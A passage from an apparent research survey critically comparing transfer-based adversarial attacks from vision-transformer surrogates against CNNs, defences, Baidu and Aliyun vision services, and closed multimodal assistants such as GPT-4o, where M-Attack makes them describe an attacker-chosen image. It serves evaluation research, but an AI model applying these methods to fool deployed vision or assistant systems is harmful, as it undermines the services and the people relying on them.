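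One possible cause is that "ViT-B/16" refers to an architecture, not a specific set of weights, so two papers can both attack from "ViT-B/16" and still use different models. Li and colleagues point out that ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ considerably as surrogates because they were trained differently. Comparisons within a paper avoid this problem, but few papers run strong generic attacks beside transformer-specific ones.

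Ren and colleagues did so from ViT-B/16, with five copies of the image per step for the generic attacks. They also added FPR to each one. These are average success rates, in percent, on six CNNs:

| Generic attack | Alone | With FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Variance tuning | 57.3 | 81.7 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| Gradient relevance attack | 68.3 | 85.3 |
| Structure-invariant attack | 69.1 | 90.4 |

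Used alone, all four generic attacks do worse than both TGR (76.2%) and FPR (83.8%). In the tests of LL2S, by contrast, the generic attack PGN did much better than both. The number of copies may again be part of the reason, but PGN is also probably a stronger attack than these four.

The right-hand column is better evidence for transformer-specific methods than a direct comparison with generic ones. FPR adds 17 to 24 points to generic attacks that already average over several copies. If FPR only had the same effect as averaging, its gain should shrink much more when the two are combined.

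*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) compares its attack, JAD, with ATT and four generic attacks. Its surrogates include ViT-B, ViT-S and DeiT-B. JAD has the highest or second-highest success rate for most pairs of surrogate and target. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, its success rate averages 93.6% over all targets and 95.3% over the transformers, so its average on CNNs must be somewhat lower.

Generators trained on self-supervised features also compete with these methods. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* reports that its generator outperforms attacks tailored to transformers, even when those attacks use a supervised ViT as their surrogate. Its targets include six CNNs as well as PiT-B and Visformer-S. The benchmark supports the generator's advantage only for CNN targets.

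### Do the gains survive a stronger base attack?

Li and colleagues first built the strongest generic attack they could without extra gradients. At each step, the attack takes a single copy of the image, adds noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the result. It then updates the pixels using a variant of momentum. The patch dropping is close to PatchOut, so this base attack already includes one idea from the transformer literature.

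Their tests use half the usual perturbation budget and 100 steps. They also use only images that every model in the main comparison classifies correctly, so clean mistakes don't inflate the results. From DeiT-B, the average success rates in percent on five CNNs, three other transformers and an MLP-Mixer are:

| Base attack | Alone | With PNA | With self-ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 9.7 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
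| Combined generic attack | 63.4 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

Better generic steps raise the success rate from 9.7% to 63.4%, much more than either transformer-specific method, PNA or the self-ensemble, adds. But PNA adds 17 points to the strong attack compared with 3 to the weak one, and the self-ensemble adds 18 compared with 1. This supports the view that tests on the basic iterative attack underrate the self-ensemble.

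The self-ensemble's gain isn't reliable across surrogates. Adding it to the strong attack raises the success rate by 9 points with BEiT-B as the surrogate but lowers it by 3 with ViT-B. PNA is steadier. Its lowest success rate across its four surrogates is 68.5%, which is higher than the strong attack alone reaches with any of them.

These averages mix CNNs with other targets, so the gains on CNNs alone could be smaller. But five of the nine targets are CNNs. If those five gained nothing, the other four would have to gain about 40 points each to produce an average gain of 17 or 18, which would be hard.

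### Is a transformer the right surrogate for a CNN?

An attacker who expects the target to be a CNN could simply use a CNN as the surrogate. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a rough comparison, with ResNet-50 left out of the targets because it is the surrogate for the generic attacks:

| Attack | Surrogate | VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 (%) | PiT, Visformer and Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
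| Momentum | ResNet-50 | 49.6 | 25.6 |
| Variance tuning | ResNet-50 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| PGN | ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 96.2 |
| TGR | ViT | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| ATT | ViT | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| LL2S | ViT | 86.8 | 85.8 |

TGR and ATT beat variance tuning from a ResNet-50 even on CNNs, although they start from vision transformers. But PGN matches LL2S on the CNNs and is well ahead of the other methods.

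OPS beats every transformer-specific attack in the benchmark on both kinds of target, even though it doesn't use a transformer. It applies many random transformations and perturbations to the image and combines the resulting gradients. This can take a lot of computation, which the benchmark's tables don't report, so much of OPS's lead may come from using more gradients. Running OPS with the ViT as the surrogate and a fixed number of gradients, with and without TGR or FPR, would show whether the architecture-specific changes still improve an attack this strong.

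Even without that test, the result shows that the transformer-specific methods help an attacker who has already chosen a transformer surrogate, but they are not currently the best way to attack CNNs or even transformers.

### Settings tuned to the targets

ATT and FPR have settings chosen separately for each surrogate. TGR uses the same scaling factors and $k$ for all four surrogates, which makes it easier to apply to a new model.

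An attacker can't measure success on a target they have no access to, so tuning an attack's settings on the reported targets makes it look more effective than it would be in practice.

In Ren and colleagues' tests, random blocks hurt FPR from every surrogate, though most from ViT-B/16. These are average success rates on six CNNs, in percent:

| Surrogate | TGR | FPR, random blocks | FPR, chosen blocks |
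|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2 | 70.7 | 83.8 |
| CaiT-S | 82.8 | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| PiT-T | 77.4 | 76.0 | 82.4 |
| DeiT-B | 84.2 | 85.9 | 87.9 |

FPR does worse than TGR from three of the four surrogates when its blocks are chosen at random, so its lead on CNNs depends on finding good blocks. Random choice is a pessimistic test, since an attacker could follow the paper's advice on spacing the blocks. FPR also never does worse than TGR when one of the chosen blocks is left out. But the paper tests these changes on the same 13 models as its main results, so it doesn't show how well the chosen blocks work on new targets.

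Li and colleagues used a better procedure. They tuned every method on 500 separate images, then tested it on 15 additional models not used for tuning. Their main conclusions held on the new models, although the top-ranked attack changed.

They also corrected a smaller flaw in many papers, which feed the adversarial image straight into the target even though a deployed classifier usually resizes and crops its input first. With resizing and cropping included, the basic iterative attack from a ResNet-50 succeeded 12.2% of the time instead of 13.8%. This step probably affects all attacks in a comparison, so it matters more for estimating real danger than for ranking the attacks.

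### Are newer CNNs harder to fool?

The CNNs in the first table date from 2015 and 2016, so the results on them might not hold for newer designs such as ConvNeXt, a CNN that takes several design principles from vision transformers.

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who combined their strong generic attack with the Skip Gradient Method. With half the usual budget, the success rates in percent were:

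| Target | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 92.1 | 63.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 71.5 | 66.3 |

Attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 transfer much less well to newer CNNs than to older ones, while attacks crafted on ViT-B transfer almost as well. The ResNet-50's advantage shrinks from more than 25 points on the two older targets to 8 on EfficientNetV2 and 5 on ConvNeXt. Testing on older CNNs therefore makes transformer surrogates look worse, relative to a ResNet-50, than testing on newer ones.

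The Skip Gradient Method isn't specific to transformers, so this table doesn't show whether the gains of PNA, TGR or ATT carry over to ConvNeXt. Ren and colleagues' results on somewhat newer targets suggest that gains don't have to be smaller on harder targets. From ViT-B/16, FPR fools EfficientNet-B0 90.3% of the time and ResNeXt-50 only 68.3%, but it gains 30 points over momentum on ResNeXt-50, close to its average gain of 34 on the six CNNs.

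ConvNeXt is also an excellent surrogate. Li and colleagues used ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate for an attack that treats the network's nonlinear functions as linear during backpropagation. The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, close to their best result of 81.4% with the DeiT-B self-ensemble, and it ranked first on the 15 additional models. Some of the advantage attributed to transformer surrogates may therefore come from modern design or training instead of attention.

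### Why 40% success can mean almost nothing

Mistakes on clean images inflate success rates most on defended networks. Suppose that a target misclassifies a share $c$ of the clean images and that the attack fools it on a share $s$ of the rest. If the images it already gets wrong stay wrong, the reported success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = c + (1 - c)\,s$$

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic iterative attack transfers so badly that its 39.7% against the adversarially trained network is a reasonable estimate of $c$. TGR's 45.4% then corresponds to $s = 9.5\%$, the share of images TGR makes the network misclassify among those it would otherwise get right. The same calculation gives 8% for LL2S, the strongest of these attacks on ordinary CNNs.

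Ren and colleagues' results show the same floor. Plain momentum's success rate on ordinary CNNs ranges from 50% to 67% depending on the surrogate, but on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it stays between 43.9% and 46.1%. FPR with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate raises the rate only to 50.7%.

The defended CNNs in the TGR paper, Inception networks trained partly on adversarial images from other models, are much harder to fool than ordinary CNNs. Plain momentum with PiT-B as the surrogate succeeds only 17.1% of the time. TGR's lead over variance tuning is also smaller than on ordinary CNNs, at 6 points with PiT-B and less than 2 with the other three surrogates. PNA does worse than variance tuning with three surrogates and matches it with CaiT-S/24. ATT keeps a lead of 7 to 15 points.

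The surrogate can matter a lot here too. Zhang and colleagues attacked three similar defended networks with GI-MI, which had an average success rate of 17.6% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 27.0% with Swin-T and 48.5% with ViT-B/16. A natural explanation for the gap between Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 is that these networks learned to resist perturbations from CNNs, and perturbations from a ViT look different. But Swin-T did much worse than ViT-B/16, so a transformer surrogate isn't enough by itself. The choice matters less with PGN, which reached 59.0% from Inception-v3, 68.8% from ViT-B/16 and 70.5% from Swin-T.

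### Purification and other defences

Some defences try to clean the image before classifying it. HGD is a denoiser trained so that the classifier responds to the cleaned image as it would to the unperturbed image. NRP is a network trained without labels to remove adversarial perturbations. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. Randomized smoothing (RS) instead classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common prediction.

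These are the benchmark's success rates, in percent. The transformer-specific attacks use the ViT surrogate, and the other two use ResNet-50:

| Attack | Adversarially trained | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative (ResNet-50) | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| PNA with PatchOut | 42.9 | 37.2 | 32.7 | 51.3 | 25.4 |
| TGR | 45.4 | 47.1 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 |
| ATT | 45.2 | 49.7 | 36.1 | 60.7 | 33.4 |
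| FPR | 46.4 | 47.0 | 35.4 | 63.0 | 30.9 |
| LL2S | 44.5 | 70.7 | 40.8 | 75.2 | 57.4 |
| OPS (ResNet-50) | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

HGD and DiffPure are the most informative columns, because a weak attack scores below 10% on both. TGR, ATT and FPR get past HGD about half the time and past DiffPure about a third of the time. LL2S does much better, with 70.7% against HGD and 57.4% against DiffPure. OPS beats them all against every defence, so its lead on undefended networks isn't due to perturbations that a defence would remove.

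A defence can also reverse a ranking. The generator trained on self-supervised features does well on ordinary CNNs, but NRP cuts its success rate to 15.3%, far below even the basic iterative attack's rate. Perhaps its perturbations have a regular structure that NRP easily detects. DiffPure doesn't have the same effect, since the generator still succeeds against it 46.9% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested the attacks with and without purification on the same 13 models, including the surrogate. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, NRP purification lowers momentum's average success rate from 54.4% to 42.1%, TGR's from 78.6% to 61.6% and FPR's from 85.4% to 69.2%. TGR's gain over momentum falls from 24 points to about 20, and FPR's from 31 to 27, so both keep most of their advantage. JPEG compression, a defence that needs much less computation, lowers the success rates of TGR and FPR by only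 about a point.

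## Do the gains reach commercial models?

A commercial image service is a harder test than a public network with a defence added. The attacker doesn't know the service's architecture, training data or image preprocessing, and the service's labels may differ from ImageNet's. The most direct evidence on the attention and token gradient methods comes from a test with 50 images.

### Fifty images on Baidu and Aliyun

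The test is in an appendix to *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*. Ren and colleagues made adversarial images on ViT-B/16 with three methods, each built on the momentum attack, and sent them to the image services of Baidu Cloud and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. They used only images whose clean versions got the right label. The last column shows the paper's averages on 12 public models, also in percent.

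| Attack | Baidu Cloud | Aliyun | Public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 78 | 78 | 76.9 |
| GNS | 76 | 74 | 77.3 |
| FPR | 86 | 80 | 84.3 |

All three attacks fool the commercial services about as often as they fool public models. This is worrying for the services, although the margin of error is wide with only 50 images. The 95% confidence interval for TGR's 78% runs from about 65% to 87%.

The ranking is much less certain. FPR leads TGR by four images on Baidu and one on Aliyun. In the best case for FPR, it would have fooled Baidu on every image that TGR did and on four more. If the two attacks were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen by chance one time in eight.

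The test doesn't include a plain momentum attack, so it can't show how much any of the three methods gains over that baseline. Momentum averages 50.9% on the public models, and a similar rate on Baidu would mean the gains carry over almost in full. But Baidu might also be easy to fool with any perturbation from a ViT. The test also omits PNA with PatchOut, which Ren and colleagues include in their main tests. GNS apparently ran without HFA, the other half of the full method.

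The appendix also doesn't define a wrong answer, which matters for a service with many labels. Baidu Cloud recognises more than 100,000 categories, according to Zhang and colleagues, who tested their generic attack AFA on it. The label for a photograph of a beagle could change from "beagle" to "dog" or to a similar breed, and a strict comparison of labels would count either change as a success.

### Methods without a commercial test

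Zhu and colleagues report no tests of GNS-HFA on commercial models, and Guesmi and Shafique report no such tests of TESSER. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* includes no commercial tests either. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers eight public models and five defences, but no commercial service.

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG before testing them. Many studies test the images as floating-point numbers, but a real attacker has to upload a file to a commercial service. Rounding to whole pixel values should weaken the attacks only slightly, since it moves each value by at most half a level and the usual budget is 16 levels. JPEG compression and resizing change the image more, but in the public tests they weakened the attacks by only a point or two.

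LL2S has no commercial test, but *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* tests four public vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and DeepSeek-VL, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received images made on ViT-B/16 and had to pick the best label for each from a list of 1,000.

LL2S beat the runner-up, the generic attack PGN, by only 2.2 points on average, compared with about 10 points on ordinary classifiers with the same surrogate. Most of the 2.2-point lead comes from Qwen, where LL2S was 5.5 points ahead of the next attack, and InternVL, where it was 2.6 points ahead. Its combined lead on LLaVA and DeepSeek was less than a point.

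Mistakes on clean images, which count as successes for every attack, may explain part of this drop. But the models would have to mislabel 78% of the clean images for these mistakes alone to shrink a 10-point lead to 2.2 points. More likely, part of LL2S's advantage doesn't carry over to this kind of model.

### Generic attacks on cloud services

Some papers on generic attacks include larger tests on commercial models. *StyLess* (2023) used 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 surrogate and Google Cloud Vision, which returns a list of labels for each image. The baseline attack, which combined momentum with several input transformations, succeeded 75.6% of the time. Adding StyLess raised this to 85.2%, a gain of 9.6 points, which is well beyond chance for 1,000 images.

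Google's service doesn't support all of ImageNet's categories, so the StyLess test counted a success whenever the service's own top label changed. This measure includes trivial changes, such as from "bird" to "beak", that aren't mistakes. Sending the same photographs with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation would show how many labels change even when the noise isn't designed to fool the model.

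Zhang and colleagues tested AFA on Baidu Cloud with two criteria for success. The looser required a wrong top label, and the stricter required all five top labels to be wrong. AFA beat the other attacks by at least 5 points under both, but with 60 images, 5 points is three images. Although the paper uses ViT-B/16 in its tests on public models, the surrogate for Baidu Cloud was Inception-v3, so the result doesn't show how well AFA's images transfer from a transformer to Baidu Cloud.

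Other tests on Google Cloud Vision were targeted, and an attack succeeded if the chosen label, or one close in meaning, appeared in the returned list. This criterion is more demanding and more reliable. An unrelated label such as "scorpion" will hardly ever appear for a clean photograph, so nearly every success is due to the attack.

Three of these tests give success rates:

- *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) introduced DWP, which removes varying sets of weights from its surrogates, four ordinary CNNs.
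- *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested RAP, which looks for flat regions of the loss, with a ResNet-50 surrogate.
- *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) compared its attack, S⁴ST, with M3D, which uses a trained generator.

| New attack | Images | Comparison attack (%) | New attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
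| DWP | 100 | 27 | 50 |
| RAP | 500 | 46.4 | 68.4 |
| S⁴ST | 100 | 35 | 57 |

With several surrogates instead of one, S⁴ST reached 70%.

The DWP test is the most relevant to vision transformers because DWP alters the surrogate during the attack, as head dropping and LL2S do. Two earlier methods of this kind, one of them Ghost Networks, reached 43% and 42% in the same test. So altering the surrogate can clearly help against a commercial service, at least when the surrogates are CNNs. The order of the three methods is less certain, since DWP's lead over Ghost Networks is seven images out of 100.

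A fourth targeted test, in *Everywhere Attack* (2025), had less favourable results for transfer to Google's service. It used 100 images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Google Cloud Vision was much harder to attack than the public models in the paper, though the paper's method still improved on the baselines.

The rates in the table aren't comparable across rows, even though the service is the same, because the attacks, images and target labels all differ. The papers also describe Google's output differently. The RAP paper counts ten labels per image, while the DWP paper describes a list of only the labels with more than 50% confidence. A longer list gives the target label more chances to appear.

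### Do rankings on ImageNet models carry over?

The results on Google's service suggest that a large improvement on public models usually carries over in part. RAP and StyLess provide the best evidence, because their samples are large and their gains are well beyond what chance would explain.

These tests don't show whether a whole ranking carries over to commercial models. The RAP paper chose one attack for its commercial test because it had done best on public models, and compared it with a single baseline. StyLess was also compared with only one baseline on Google's service. Such a test can confirm that the winner beats its baseline, but can't show whether the attack in fourth place on ImageNet models would have done better on Google's service. There may also be a selection effect, since researchers whose gain disappeared on a commercial service would have little reason to publish that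 test.

Only the 50-image test allows a comparison of how transformer-specific methods rank on public and commercial models. FPR comes first on both commercial services, as it does on public models. TGR and GNS swap places, but the swap isn't meaningful because they are within half a point of each other on the public models and within two images on each service.

A reliable ranking would take many more images. If success rates are near 80% and the two attacks' results are independent, a test needs about 1,000 images per attack to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The usual ImageNet test is about this size, and StyLess shows that a test this large is feasible on a commercial service. The test needs fewer images if both attacks use the same ones and mostly succeed on the same ones.

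*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), the largest study of this question, tested transfer attacks on major cloud vision platforms. It found that no surrogate architecture was consistently the best, and that simpler surrogates didn't reliably help, contrary to some earlier laboratory results. The best surrogate on ImageNet models, such as PiT-B for TGR, may therefore not be the best against a commercial service. But the study appeared before TGR, ATT, FPR and LL2S, so it doesn't show how those methods would rank.

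### Attacks on closed multimodal assistants

Vision transformers have been more prominent as surrogates in attacks on commercial assistants such as GPT-4o. These attacks mostly use CLIP, a family of models trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. Many CLIP models use a vision transformer to process images.

The best-known example is M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). Its three surrogates are all CLIP vision transformers, which differ in size and training data. The attacker alters one image to make the assistant describe it as if it were a second image, which the attacker has chosen. At each step, M-Attack takes random crops and changes the first image to make the surrogates' embeddings of the two images more alike. The paper's full title gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The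 paper also includes tests on versions of Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0.

M-Attack relies on matching embeddings, random cropping and an ensemble of surrogates, and it updates the pixels with the sign of an ordinary gradient. It does not cut attention gradients or damp token gradients. Its results therefore show that vision transformers can be effective surrogates against commercial assistants, but they are not evidence that PNA, TGR or ATT help.

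The paper's comparisons also don't isolate which part of M-Attack matters most. It compares M-Attack with AttackVLM, SSA-CWA, AnyAttack and AdvDiffVLM. The last three use the surrogates from their own papers, so M-Attack's lead over those three could come from its choice of CLIP models as well as from its cropping.

These attacks use tokens mainly to define their objective. CLIP's vision transformers compute the image embedding from the class token after the last block, so M-Attack uses the class token only at that depth, whereas the self-ensemble attacks it after every block. FOA-Attack, a 2025 successor, also groups the patch tokens of the two images into clusters and matches them, and it adjusts the weight of each surrogate during the attack.

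*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) ran both attacks on four public multimodal models. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Target | M-Attack, targeted | FOA-Attack, targeted | M-Attack, untargeted | FOA-Attack, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.5 | 3.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.8 | 14.3 | 35.4 | 37.3 |
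| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.7 | 28.3 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 13.4 | 15.4 | 38.6 | 43.2 |
| Average | 14.1 | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.0 |

FOA-Attack does better in every row, but only by an average of 1.3 points in the targeted test and 2.4 in the untargeted one. It also changes the surrogate weights, so the benefit of matching patch tokens may be even smaller.

Attack success depends much more on the target model than on which of these two attacks is used. Both do best against LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP vision transformer to process images. An attack on CLIP surrogates may transfer especially well to an assistant with a CLIP component. Companies usually don't disclose the image encoders in their closed assistants, so an attacker can't tell in advance whether the same advantage applies.

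PNA and TGR change only the backward pass, so in principle they could work with M-Attack's loss and surrogates. Running M-Attack with and without one of these methods, on the same images and commercial assistants, would test whether that method's gains reach those assistants.

### Why caption scores aren't misclassification rates

M-Attack's "over 90%" is not comparable to FPR's 86% on Baidu, because the FPR test counts any wrong label from a classifier as a success, while the M-Attack test requires an assistant's free-text answer to resemble a description of one particular other image.

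In the 2026 paper, the evaluation scores each pair of answers for similarity and counts a success if the score passes a set threshold. The success rate therefore depends on the threshold and the similarity measure as well as on the attack.

For example, suppose the original photograph shows a dog on a beach and the target image shows a cyclist in a street. If the assistant answers "a person standing outdoors", an untargeted test would probably count a success because the answer doesn't mention the dog. In a targeted test, the answer matches the target's person and outdoor setting but omits the bicycle and the street, so a loose threshold would count it as a success and a strict one would count it as a failure.

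The reverse can happen too. An answer such as "a dog beside a cyclist" contains much of the target description, but a classifier that labeled the same image "dog" would still be right.

M-Attack's success rate depends heavily on the criterion. In the table above, its average over the same four models is three times as high in the untargeted test as in the targeted one, and its rate on Qwen is six times as high. Its targeted average of 14.1% is far below the rate in its paper's title. The two papers use different target models, images and scoring, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong, but a success rate for M-Attack is hard to interpret without the details of the test.

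Caption scores, like misclassification rates, need a clean baseline. Two unrelated photographs can both contain a person, a street or a tree, so their descriptions may already be somewhat similar. Scoring the assistant's descriptions of clean images against the targets would show how often they pass the threshold without an attack.

The closest equivalent to an ImageNet test is in the LL2S paper, where a multimodal model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Its scores are not interchangeable with a classifier's, because the prompt and the length of the list can affect the answer. But researchers could run the same test on a closed assistant, using a plain momentum attack from the same surrogate as the baseline.

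### Old versions of changing services

None of these tests includes an assistant released in 2026, so they don't show how well the attacks work on current ones. M-Attack's closed targets date from early 2025 or before. The 2026 paper adds GPT-5, released in August 2025, but its other closed targets are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0.

It is even harder to tell which model a cloud vision service was running during a test, because a provider can replace the model without changing the service's name. The published tests on Google Cloud Vision span 2022 to 2025 and may not all have attacked the same model. If a new attack scores higher than one from three years earlier, the attack may be better or the service may have become easier to fool. Rerunning the older attack on the same day as the new one would distinguish between these explanations. Ren and colleagues ran their three methods side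 by side, but they give no date or version for either service, so if a later test got different rates, readers couldn't tell whether the services had changed.
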